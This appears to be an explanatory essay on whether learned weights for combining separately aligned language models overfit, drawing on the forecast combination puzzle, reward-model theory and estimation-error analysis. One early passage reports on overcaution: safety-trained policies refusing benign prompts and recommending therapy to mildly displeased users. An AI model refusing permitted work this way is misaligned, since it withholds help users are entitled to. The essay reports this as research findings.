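# Do optimized weights for combining aligned models overfit as forecast combination weights do?

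## What does it mean to combine aligned models with weights?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by giving a probability to every possible next word, choosing one, and repeating. Developers align such a model by training it further until its responses fit some human value, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A developer who wants both can train one model for each value, then combine the two using a number for each model that sets how much it counts. These numbers are the combination weights, or weights for short. Engineers often use "weights" for the billions of numbers inside each network too, but we call those parameters.

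One way to choose the weights is to try many settings on a set of example prompts and keep the one that scores best. Weights chosen this way can overfit, meaning they fit the quirks of those examples and perform worse on others. People who combine economic or weather forecasts face the same risk.

### Training a model toward one value

Alignment usually starts with people reading two responses to the same prompt and picking the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score r that reproduces their picks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method, which assumes that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being picked, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%.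 Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the picks people made.

The language model comes next. Seen as a rule that gives each possible response y a probability π(y), it is called a policy. Developers use reinforcement learning to move probability toward responses with high reward, and they charge a penalty for straying from the model they started with, the reference policy π_ref. The training maximizes

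E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Rafailov and colleagues also note that without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

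A reward model can measure only what its judges were looking for. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gathered two sets of comparisons at Anthropic. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for assistance and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and marked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, which means that the two values conflicted in these data and were not merely unrelated.

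Helpfulness and harmlessness can favor different responses to the same prompt. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on training with separate judgments of the two values, uses the prompt "How to become a serial killer" to compare a complete, well-organized answer with a refusal that mentions the legal risks. The answer is rated more helpful, but the refusal is rated more harmless. Few people would hesitate over that choice, but innocent requests that look dangerous are harder to handle. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes how stronger safety training can lead to exaggerated refusal of benign prompts. Bai and colleagues saw this problem early in their project, when many of their policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest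 displeasure. They explain that a flat refusal already earns a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while being helpful is hard.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured the conflict by training 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On XSTest, a set of prompts built to expose needless refusals, the harmlessness-only models ranked the responses correctly for 98.7% of the prompts that should be refused and 5.8% of those that should be answered. The models trained on both kinds of data got right only 57% of the helpfulness cases and 62% of the harmlessness cases that at least one model trained on a single kind had got right. This is a demanding comparison, because a case counts if either single-kind model got it right, and all the models were small ones from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families.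 Bai and colleagues, who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, found that larger reward models improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness at once.

So some of the conflict may come from a shortage of capacity. The rest is a disagreement about how much risk a useful answer may carry, which more capacity can't resolve. Mixing the data requires deciding this before training. Combining separately trained models postpones the decision until the combination weights are chosen.

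### Merging the parameters

The first way to combine models is merging, which takes a weighted sum of their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … = Σ wᵢθᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the full list of parameters of model i, so each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters in the original models. The merged model is a single network and takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals.

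It is a little surprising that this works, because neural networks are far from linear. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes. Two networks trained independently will therefore have unrelated units in the same positions, and averaging them usually produces a network that performs far worse than either. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model avoid this because their units still correspond and their parameters remain close. If both models are near a minimum of their loss (a measure of error), the loss of their equal-weight average exceeds the average of their two losses by at most (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' parameters and K limits how sharply the loss can curve.

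Many merging methods instead apply the weights to each model's parameter changes from a shared starting model, θ₀, so the formula becomes θ = θ₀ + Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀). When the weights sum to one, θ₀ cancels and the two formulas agree. Otherwise, θ₀ gets the remaining weight, 1 − Σwᵢ, and the sum of the weights sets how far the merged model moves from θ₀.

### Mixing the outputs

Output mixing keeps the models separate and combines the probabilities they assign. The training objective leads, in three steps, to a weighted product of those probabilities rather than a plain average.

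**Find the best policy for one reward.** Define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the training objective and rearranging gives, for any policy π,

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the second term on the right-hand side depends on π, and it is best when the divergence is zero, which happens exactly when π = π_r. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up according to its reward.

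**Multiply the policies.** Suppose each policy πᵢ is the best one for its own reward rᵢ, with the same reference policy and the same β throughout (unequal values of β would change what the weights mean). Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply:

Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ = π_ref(y)^(Σwᵢ) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β) / Π Zᵢ^wᵢ.

**Let the weights sum to one.** The first factor is then just π_ref(y). The denominator is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. What remains is π_ref(y) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β), which by the first step is the best policy for the weighted reward Σ wᵢrᵢ. In short,

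π_w(y) ∝ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ.

If the weights do not sum to one, the product needs an extra factor, π_ref(y)^(1 − Σwᵢ), which gives the leftover weight to the reference policy, just as merging gives it to the starting model. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, one aligned model mixed with its own reference. A weight of λ on the aligned model gives the same policy as training again with the penalty β/λ, so a developer can try different penalties without retraining.

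To illustrate the rule, suppose only three responses to a sensitive question are possible and each of the two policies has a weight of 0.5. Each entry in the product column is the square root of the product of the two probabilities. These entries sum to 0.754, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column.

| Response | Helpfulness policy | Harmlessness policy | Product | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
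| Full answer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.265 | 0.35 |
| Answer with cautions | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.245 | 0.32 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.245 | 0.32 |

A plain average of the probabilities would have given 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The product gives the compromise a higher probability than the average does, and it gives lower probabilities to the full answer and the refusal, because each of those is unlikely under one of the policies. With weights of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, the mixed policy's probabilities become about 0.53, 0.27 and 0.19.

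Real models have far too many possible responses for such a table. In practice, the models are combined one word at a time. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, this means adding the models' log-probabilities, each multiplied by its weight. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, multi-objective decoding, on this rule. Working word by word only approximates the rule for whole responses, and it requires running every model at every word. But the models can differ in size and design as long as they divide text into the same units. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) derives an exact formula of the same kind for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps.

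Merging has no such derivation. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, in some cases no weighted sum of the parameters yields the best policy for the weighted reward. They also compared the two methods on versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on all three, output mixing earned 12.8% more reward overall than merging. Merging remains attractive because it takes little compute to run, and most work on tuning weights concerns it.

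### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced merging as a way to trade one value against another. They started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each reward model. The tasks included summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a conversational assistant. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. They then merged the two copies' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, as (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ and recorded both rewards as they increased λ from 0 to 1.

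Multi-objective training, the rival method to rewarded soups, puts the weights on the rewards and trains a new model for each setting of the weights. Rewarded soups need only one training run per reward and can then produce every trade-off without further training. The question was how much quality they lose by skipping the extra runs.

Rame and colleagues found that merging two specialist models worked about as well as multi-objective training. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, so an equal merge did better on the two rewards than the average of the specialists' scores. To compare the full trade-off curves of the two methods, they measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Merging was slightly worse on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit summaries (1.176 against 1.186).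 In an image-captioning task, averaging two models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters but took twice the computation to run.

These results are limited evidence about conflicting values for two reasons. First, the reward models for the assistant task all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how they were built, so the experiment did not test helpfulness against harmlessness. Second, the theory depends on two working hypotheses, that merged models stay above the straight line and that no other model reachable by the same training beats them on every reward. Rame and colleagues confirmed both in experiments but proved them only approximately, for a simplified case in which the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters.

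### Stated weights and learned weights

*Rewarded soups* also describes two ways to choose λ. If a user has said how much each reward should count, λ can equal that number. Otherwise, the method is to draw many values of λ at random, score each merged model on validation examples, and keep the best one.

The first kind, stated weights, are numbers a person sets to express a judgment, for example that harmlessness should count for 60% and helpfulness for 40%. The person doesn't use data to choose them, so they cannot overfit, though the person may later wish they had chosen differently. The second kind, learned weights, come from fitting or searching on a set of examples called the tuning data.

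Output mixing turns stated weights directly into the best policy, as derived above, but there are still three reasons to learn weights. First, the guarantee does not extend to merging. Shi and colleagues warn that the best merging weights can depend on the stated ones in a complicated way, so copying the stated weights may give a worse model than other weights would. In the captioning experiments of Rame and colleagues, however, copying them came close to the optimum, as did choosing λ on a separate portion of the data. Second, the user's priorities may be unknown and have to be inferred from that user's ratings. Third, the developer often isn't trying to express a judgment about values and just wants the highest score on some set of tests.

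Shi and colleagues give an example of this last kind, in which the weights matter a great deal. They mixed the outputs of three models, one trained for coding, one for safety and one on general feedback. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 22.0 on a coding test, lower than any of the three models alone. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, it scored 45.1, higher than all of them. Equal weights are therefore not always a safe choice. But the best of the three settings was identified by the same scores reported for it, so the experiment is a small example of learning weights on the test. With only three settings to compare, luck could inflate the best score only a little, but serious searches compare many more.

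The simplest of these is grid search, which tries evenly spaced settings, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1, and keeps the best. It becomes impractical with many weights, because each additional weight multiplies the number of combinations to try.

Gradient descent scales better. It calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the score, moves all the weights slightly in the direction of improvement, and repeats. *AdaMerging* (2023) applies it to eight fine-tuned versions of an image model. The method adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of the merged model's predictions, making them less spread out across the possible answers, so it doesn't need the correct answers. One variant learns a single weight for each model, eight in all, and another learns a separate weight for each layer of each model, 1,248 in all.

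Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate setting. It keeps a population of settings, discards the poor ones and varies the good ones to make new candidates. *EvoGM* (2026) replaces the random variation with small neural networks that learn from pairs of better and worse settings found earlier in the search, and it scores every candidate on validation data. According to Song and Zheng, a typical evolutionary run may evaluate hundreds of candidates, and practitioners often score them on small subsets of the validation data to save computing time. Using small subsets makes the scores noisier, and a search over hundreds of noisy scores tends to select a candidate that scored well partly by luck.

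### Three ways for learned weights to fail

When learned weights disappoint, it helps to ask what they were supposed to beat, and on which data.

The mildest problem is a generalization gap, where the combination scores worse on new data of the same kind than on the tuning data. Some gap is almost unavoidable, because the search selects weights partly for their chance fit to the tuning data, so the gap's size is what matters. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) tries to bound it by fitting merging weights on 100 examples from each dataset and then computing an upper limit on the expected error on further examples.

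Learning the weights can be worthwhile even when the combination scores lower on new data than on the tuning data. Suppose a combination scores 80 on the tuning data and 76 on new data of the same kind. If the simple average, which gives every model the same weight, scores 74 on the new data, learning the weights gained two points. If the simple average scores 77, the developer would have done better to leave the weights equal. This second outcome is harmful overfitting. The gap between tuning and new data is four points in both cases, so detecting harmful overfitting requires a comparison with the simple average. Harmful overfitting usually comes from estimation error, the difference between the learned weights and the best possible ones that results from limited tuning data.

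Learned weights can also pass both of these tests and then fail under distribution shift, when later data differ in kind from the tuning data. New users may ask about medicine when the tuning prompts were about travel, speak another language, or have different preferences. Song and Zheng caution that a good validation score may be a poor guide when deployment differs substantially from validation. More tuning data of the old kind reduces estimation error, but it may not help here because the best weights may have changed.

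Forecasting is the natural comparison because forecasters also choose between fitting weights to a limited record and weighting every forecast equally, and they can later check which would have been better. They have made this comparison since 1969, and the simple average has matched or beaten estimated weights so often that they call the result the forecast combination puzzle.

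## How do estimated forecast weights compare with a simple average?

A combined forecast is a weighted sum of predictions of the same quantity, such as next quarter's economic growth, made by several people or statistical methods. Clements (2017), a review of the economist Clive Granger's work, describes an early example that used equal weights. In 1963, Barnard averaged two forecasts of the world's monthly airline passenger miles and got a smaller error variance.

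Forecasters call learned weights "estimated weights", and their tuning data are past forecasts and outcomes. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in 2010), Bates and Granger combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using the past errors of each to set the weights. The combination could have a lower mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) than either set alone.

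### The weights that minimize the error

Suppose that m forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and that the weights sum to one. The error of the combined forecast is then the weighted sum of the individual errors. Bates and Granger found the weights that minimize its variance for two forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended the result to any number in 1974, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field's first fifty years. The formula is

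w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1).

Here w is the column of m weights and 1 is a column of m ones. Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, not a summation sign. It is an m-by-m table with each forecast's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. A covariance is positive when two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse matrix, which undoes multiplication by Σ, and the mark in 1′ turns the column of ones into a row. Multiplying a matrix by the column 1 adds up each of its rows, so the weight on a forecast is the sum of its row in Σ⁻¹ divided by the sum of all the entries in Σ⁻¹.

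The formula follows because, when the variance of the combined error is at its minimum, every forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one forecast had a lower covariance than another, shifting a little weight from the other to it would reduce the variance. The variance is w′Σw and the covariances are the entries of Σw, so Σw = c1 for some number c. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives w = cΣ⁻¹1, and because the weights sum to one, c = 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). This c is also the variance of the best combination, which can't exceed the variance of the best single forecast because putting all the weight on that forecast is one of the options.

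For two forecasts, A and B, the weight on A comes to (σ_B² − σ_AB) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB), where σ_A² and σ_B² are the error variances and σ_AB is the covariance. Suppose A has an error variance of 4 and B has one of 6. The best weights then depend on the covariance:

| Covariance | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
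| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| 4.5 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 3.75 | 4.75 |

In the last row, B's errors are largely a magnified copy of A's. Subtracting some of B cancels part of A's error, so B gets a negative weight, and the simple average does worse than A alone.

All this assumes that Σ is known, but in practice a forecaster has to estimate it from past errors. With ten forecasts, that means estimating 10 variances and 45 covariances. Bates and Granger also proposed a simpler rule that ignores the covariances and weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. In the example, this rule gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40 in every row.

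### The same weights from a regression

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan pointed out that ordinary linear regression produces the same weights. The forecaster writes each past outcome as

outcome = w₁ · forecast₁ + … + w_m · forecast_m + error

and chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If the weights have to sum to one, the answer is identical to the Bates–Granger weights estimated from the same data. Dropping that requirement lets the regression scale the whole combination up or down. Adding a constant also lets it correct forecasts that run too high or too low on average. Granger and Ramanathan recommended the most flexible version, with a constant and no restriction on the sum. Other researchers soon disputed this advice on theoretical grounds, with real data and in simulations, as Clemen (1989) reports in *Combining forecasts*, a review and annotated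 bibliography.

Every version of the regression can reproduce the simple average by setting each weight to 1/m, so estimated weights never fit the tuning data worse than the simple average does. Giving the regression more freedom cannot worsen this fit either. Testing whether the estimated weights forecast better therefore requires later data.

### The record on later data

Clemen's bibliography lists more than 200 items from two decades of work on combining forecasts. Researchers agreed almost unanimously that combining improves accuracy, but elaborate methods had disappointed them. In many studies, Clemen writes, the simple average had "performed best or almost best." Clemen asks why it works so well and when other methods work better.

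In a large early comparison, Newbold and Granger (1974) found that weights performed poorly when they depended on estimated correlations between the errors, and concluded that forecasters should ignore the correlations. The M-competition of 1982, organized by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, compared methods on 1,001 economic series. It included two ways of combining forecasts, which both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average was the better of the two. Winkler and Makridakis then tried estimated weights on the competition's forecasts and confirmed that leaving out the correlations usually helps. The early evidence was therefore strongest against the full formula and weaker against the simpler rule based on each forecast's own past errors.

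Estimated weights sometimes beat the simple average. Agnew (1985), for example, combined the forecasts of the Blue Chip panel of economists using weights that a Bayesian rule updated over time, and the combined forecasts beat both the average and the median. Clemen describes the review as a catalog rather than a critique, and it does not count how often each method won, so its conclusion about the simple average is an expert's impression of a varied literature.

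*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) introduced the name "forecast combination puzzle". Stock and Watson used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and made a separate forecast of output growth from each of up to 73 predictors per country, such as interest rates and asset prices. These forecasts were unstable across time and countries, and on average they were worse than a forecast based only on past growth. Combining them often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations, like the mean, were those that reacted least to the forecasts' recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with the standard theory, which assumes that the relationships among the forecasts stay the same over time.

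A simple average has also beaten estimated weights in a model that few people had thought of as a combination. Analysts often predict how much a stock index will fluctuate by running a regression on its volatility the previous day and its average volatility over the past week and the past month. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* (2021) treats these three quantities as forecasts and the regression coefficients as their estimated weights. For the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a simple average of the three was much more accurate than the regression at every horizon and in different time periods. The evidence comes from a single index, but the model is standard and has only three weights, which can be estimated from a long daily record.

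### Professional forecasters, three at a time

These studies differ in their data, methods and time periods, so it is hard to say how often the simple average is more accurate. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, made the same comparison thousands of times using data from one source. They used forecasts of real gross domestic product up to the end of 2019 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions since 1968. They found every group of three forecasters who had made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods, 6,648 groups in all. For each group, they calculated the mean squared error of the simple average and of the estimated optimal weights, both on the data used to estimate the weights and on other data.

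On the estimation data, the estimated weights outperformed the simple average in every group, as they had to. On the other data, the simple average did better in about half of the groups. In the terms used for combining models, these groups showed harmful overfitting. The size of the difference also varied much more between groups on the other data than on the estimation data.

The 6,648 groups overlap heavily, because as few as 36 forecasters can form that many groups of three. The survey therefore provides far fewer than 6,648 independent tests. The design also favored the estimated weights in one respect, because a group of three has only two weights to estimate (the third follows from the sum). Even so, the fact that estimated weights had fit a group's past forecasts better was almost no help in predicting which method would do better on new ones.

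In this survey, the simple average roughly tied with its rivals, with a record of about half, and needed no data to set its weights. This is a weaker result than the usual version of the forecast combination puzzle, in which the simple average beats them.

### Where estimated weights win

The M4 competition of 2018, a successor to the M-competition, had 100,000 series. Montero-Manso and colleagues took second place with estimated weights. Their method calculated 42 features of each series, and a machine-learning algorithm used them to choose weights for nine standard forecasting methods. The algorithm learned from many series at once, so it could identify, for example, which methods tend to suit short series with a strong trend. Wang and colleagues note that the top three entries all learned across the whole dataset in this way.

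Simple combinations also did well. A median of four simple methods came sixth, and an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the entrants combined different forecasts. But it does show that estimated weights can perform very well when thousands of series are used to estimate them, whereas Bates and Granger's method uses only the history of the series being forecast.

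Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) make a closer comparison in *The Simulacrum*. They simulated series that mixed two standard types of process, ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Each series had its own random mixing weight, and the same random shocks drove both parts. They trained a neural network to forecast these mixtures, then compared it on real data with an equal-weight average of two other networks, one trained on each type of process. The table gives the share of series on which the network trained on mixtures had the lower error.

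| Real data | Series won against equal weights |
|---|---|
| Tourism, yearly | 59.1% |
| M1 (the 1982 competition), quarterly | 54.9% |
| Tourism, quarterly | 52.9% |
| M4, yearly | 50.7% |
| M4, quarterly | 50.3% |
| M1, yearly | 48.2% |

The network usually came out ahead of equal weights, but on the M4 data its share of wins was less than one percentage point above 50%. These shares count wins regardless of their size. Montero-Manso and Scharth read the results as support for equal weights as a robust choice, since a network trained directly for accuracy improved on them so little.

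Estimated weights beat a simple average for 949 of 1,121 pairs of language models, or 85%, in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The study combined the probabilities that each pair gave for yes-or-no questions about real events, taken from ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability. It compared a weighted sum with learned weights to the simple mean by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

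Peng and colleagues also tried weighting each forecast's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For a yes-or-no question, this is the same weighted product of probabilities that output mixing uses for language models. Learned weights beat equal weights for 861 pairs, or 77%.

The conditions were favorable for estimating weights. Every group of models had answered at least 1,006 of the same questions, and Peng and colleagues used a random half of these to estimate just two weights. The test questions were therefore of the same kind as the tuning questions. Some were variants of one another, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. A forecaster who fits weights to past data can't be sure that future data will be similar.

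The learned weights also did not have to sum to one. In one pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a weight of 0.53 and GPT-4o got 0.13, so the combination lowered the predicted probabilities by about a third. If both models tend to overestimate the probability of "yes", much of the gain could come from this correction, which the simple mean cannot make. Peng and colleagues tested whether recalibrating a single model would do as well, and the recalibrated model matched the best pair in only 2 of 16 groups. A more direct check would be to multiply the simple mean by one learned factor and see how much of the learned weights' advantage remains. Without that check, the 85% is good evidence that learning something from the data helps, but weaker evidence that unequal weights do.

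### What accuracy tests can detect

Most of these comparisons show which combination had the smaller error. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, researchers usually use a significance test. They start by assuming that the simple average is at least as accurate as the estimated weights, and reject that assumption only if the estimated weights do better by a margin that is large relative to the noise.

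Frazier, Covey and colleagues show in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) that such tests can rarely distinguish between two weightings of the same forecasts. They simulated a series in which each value depended on the previous two, and combined two models that each used only one of those values. Because they had built the series, they knew the best weight for the first model. They fitted the models and weights on half of each sample and compared accuracy on the other half.

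When the best weight was 0.25, equal weights were clearly wrong, but the test detected this less than half the time in every sample of under 1,000 observations. This held for single-number forecasts scored by squared error and for probability distributions scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. When the simple average was the best choice, the test almost never rejected it, although a test at the usual 5% level allows one false rejection in twenty.

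The example of forecasts A and B helps explain why. With a covariance of 3, the variance of the combined error is 3.75 + 4(w − 0.75)², where w is the weight on A. This curve is flat near its lowest point, so missing the best weight by 0.10 raises the variance only from 3.75 to 3.79, and using equal weights raises it to 4.00. The best-weighted and equally weighted combinations also contain the same two forecasts and share most of their errors, which are large compared with the difference between the two combinations. If the errors are normally distributed and independent over time, a forecaster who already knew the best weights would need about 170 periods, or more than 42 years of quarterly data, to have an even chance of showing at the 5% level that they beat the simple average.

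Real forecasters have to estimate the weights, and often the parameters of the individual models as well. Frazier and colleagues prove that the noise from estimating the models can swamp even large differences between weights. They also prove that the test statistic doesn't follow the normal distribution that researchers use to judge significance, which is why the test in their simulation was too cautious.

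This weakens one common argument for the simple average. A finding that estimated weights did not significantly outperform it does not show that the two are equally good. Equal accuracy is the test's default assumption, and with a few dozen or even a few hundred observations, the result would often be non-significant if better weights existed. Likewise, a small advantage for estimated weights on one series is weak evidence for them, because it is well within the noise.

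Counting wins across many groups or series does not require a significance test, but the count is still affected by noise. If chance decides most individual comparisons, the share of wins will be close to half even when one method is slightly better on average. The even split in the Survey of Professional Forecasters could mean that the two methods are equally accurate, or that one has an edge too small to show up in records of this length. The distinction matters little when choosing a method for a single short record, because the expected gain is small either way, but a small edge adds up over thousands of forecasts.

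Frazier and colleagues blame the usual two-step procedure, which fits each model separately and then fits the weights with the models held fixed. They propose fitting the models and weights together, so that each model is adapted to its role in the combination. When they did this for daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index, the estimated combination clearly beat equal weights. But this approach requires control over the models. Someone who combines survey answers can't refit the respondents, and a developer who merges finished language models does so to avoid the retraining that joint fitting would require.

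## Why can estimation error cancel the gain from better weights?

Estimating weights brings the combination closer to the best possible weights, which reduces the forecast error, but it also adds noise because those weights can't be estimated exactly from limited data. The simple average avoids this noise but gives up the gain from better weights. For unbiased forecasts, a short formula compares the gain with the noise.

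### The break-even rule

Suppose a forecaster uses regression on T past periods to estimate weights for m forecasts. The weights have to sum to one, so there are m − 1 to estimate. Let V* be the error variance with the best weights and V_eq the variance with equal weights. Elliott and Liao compare the relative gain from the best weights with the relative cost of estimating them. Estimation pays only if

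(V_eq − V*) / V* > (m − 1) / T.

The right-hand side is the cost under favorable conditions, in which the variances and covariances of the errors never change.

The variance added by estimating the weights is easy to derive for two forecasts. Let e₁ and e₂ be their errors, d = e₁ − e₂, and w the weight on the first forecast. The combined error is e₂ + w·d, so finding w is a regression with one coefficient. Missing the best weight by some amount raises the variance by the square of that amount times var(d). By the usual formula for the precision of a regression coefficient, the average squared miss is about V*/(T·var(d)), where V* is the error variance at the best weight and T is the number of past observations. The var(d) terms cancel, so the added variance averages about V*/T. Each further weight adds another V*/T, however similar or different the forecasts are.

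Now take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is 0.8 × √1.2 = 0.876, so:

- The best weight on the first forecast is (1.2 − 0.876) / (1 + 1.2 − 2 × 0.876) = 0.324 / 0.447 = 0.72.
- The variance with the best weights is (1 × 1.2 − 0.876²) / 0.447 = 0.966.
- The variance with equal weights is (1 + 1.2 + 2 × 0.876) / 4 = 0.988.

Weights of 0.72 and 0.28 are far from equal, but the gain over equal weights is only 0.022/0.966, or 2.3%. If the forecaster has to estimate one weight from T observations, they break even when 1/T = 0.023, or at about 43 observations.

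| Past periods | Typical error in the estimated weight | Expected variance with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.014 |
| 43 | 0.22 | 0.988 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.975 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.968 |

With 20 periods, the estimated weights do worse than the simple average and even worse than the first forecast alone, which has a variance of 1. They match the simple average at 43 periods, when the typical error in the estimated weight is as large as the distance between the optimal weight, 0.72, and the equal weight, 0.50.

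With ten forecasts and the same 2.3% gain, estimating the nine weights takes about 390 observations to break even. In quarterly data, that is more than 97 years, compared with almost 11 years for the 43 observations needed with two forecasts. Both break-even points are slightly too low because (m − 1)/T is an approximation for long records. If the errors are normally distributed and independent over time, the exact loss from estimating the weights is (m − 1)/(T − m), which raises the break-even points from 43 to about 45 and from 390 to about 399.

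The rule is hard to apply because the forecaster doesn't know the true gain. The gain measured on the tuning data is too large, because the regression also fits the noise in those data. On average this inflates the gain by (m − 1)/T, the same amount that estimation error removes on new data. The forecaster should therefore expect a benefit only if the measured gain exceeds about 2(m − 1)/T. In the example with 43 periods, the measured gain averages 4.6%, although the estimated weights do no better than the simple average on new data.

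In *When to choose the simple average in forecast combination*, Blanc and Setzer (2016) turned this kind of comparison into rules for choosing between the simple average and optimized weights. The rules consider how long the tuning record is and how much the quantities behind the weights later change. In their empirical evaluation, following these rules beat every other combination strategy they considered.

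### What noisy weights do to a forecast

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to estimation error in the weights. They support this with a simulation and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson, in which the advantage of the simple average was too small to matter in practice. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later*, restates the argument as a comparison of squared bias with variance. Equal weights are biased because they miss the best weights by a fixed amount, while estimated weights are noisy. When the forecasts have similar error variances, the squared bias of equal weights is often smaller than the variance of estimated weights.

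Smith and Wallis also defended the old advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights. In the example, weighting each forecast in inverse proportion to its mean squared error gives the first one a weight of 1.2/2.2 = 0.55, well below the full formula's 0.72. But with normally distributed errors, the forecaster can estimate this weight about five times as precisely. This is because the two forecasts' errors tend to be large in the same periods, so the ratio of their variances is fairly stable from sample to sample. After 20 periods, the expected variance is 0.982, compared with 0.988 for the simple average and 1.014 for the full formula. The full formula needs about 65 periods to do as well as the inverse weights.

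Bates and Granger's original theory treats the weights as fixed numbers. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) worked out what changes when the weights are estimated from data and are therefore random. A combination of unbiased forecasts can then be biased. For forecasts y₁ and y₂, with weight w on the first, the bias is cov(w, y₁ − y₂).

Suppose the outcome is 10. The second forecast is always 10, and the first is 9 or 11 with equal probability, so both are unbiased. If the estimated weight on the first forecast is 0.4 when that forecast is 9 and 0.6 when it is 11, the combination is either 9.6 or 10.6. Its average is 10.1, a bias of 0.1. Weights and forecasts can be related in this way because both often come from the same data. Adding a constant to the combination can offset the bias.

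Random weights also raise the variance of the combined forecast. If the weights are independent of the forecasts, the increase is var(w)·var(y₁ − y₂). For regression weights, this is the V*/T term in the break-even rule. As a result, the "optimal" combination may be worse than the simple average, or even worse than one of the individual forecasts.

Claeskens and colleagues measured both effects in a simulation modeled on one by Smith and Wallis. They generated series in which each value depended on the previous two, made one forecast from each of those two values, and estimated the weight from 30 observations. They repeated this a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the optimal weights raised the error variance by 3% to 4%, close to the one-thirtieth that the rule predicts. When one forecast was much better, estimating the weights helped,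 in the best case reducing the variance from 2.71 to 2.28. The squared bias was negligible in every setting, so bias seems to have little practical importance here, and the harm comes from the extra variance.

### Why the gain is often small

For two forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂², the gain from the best weights is

V_eq − V* = (σ₁² − σ₂²)² / (4·var(d)).

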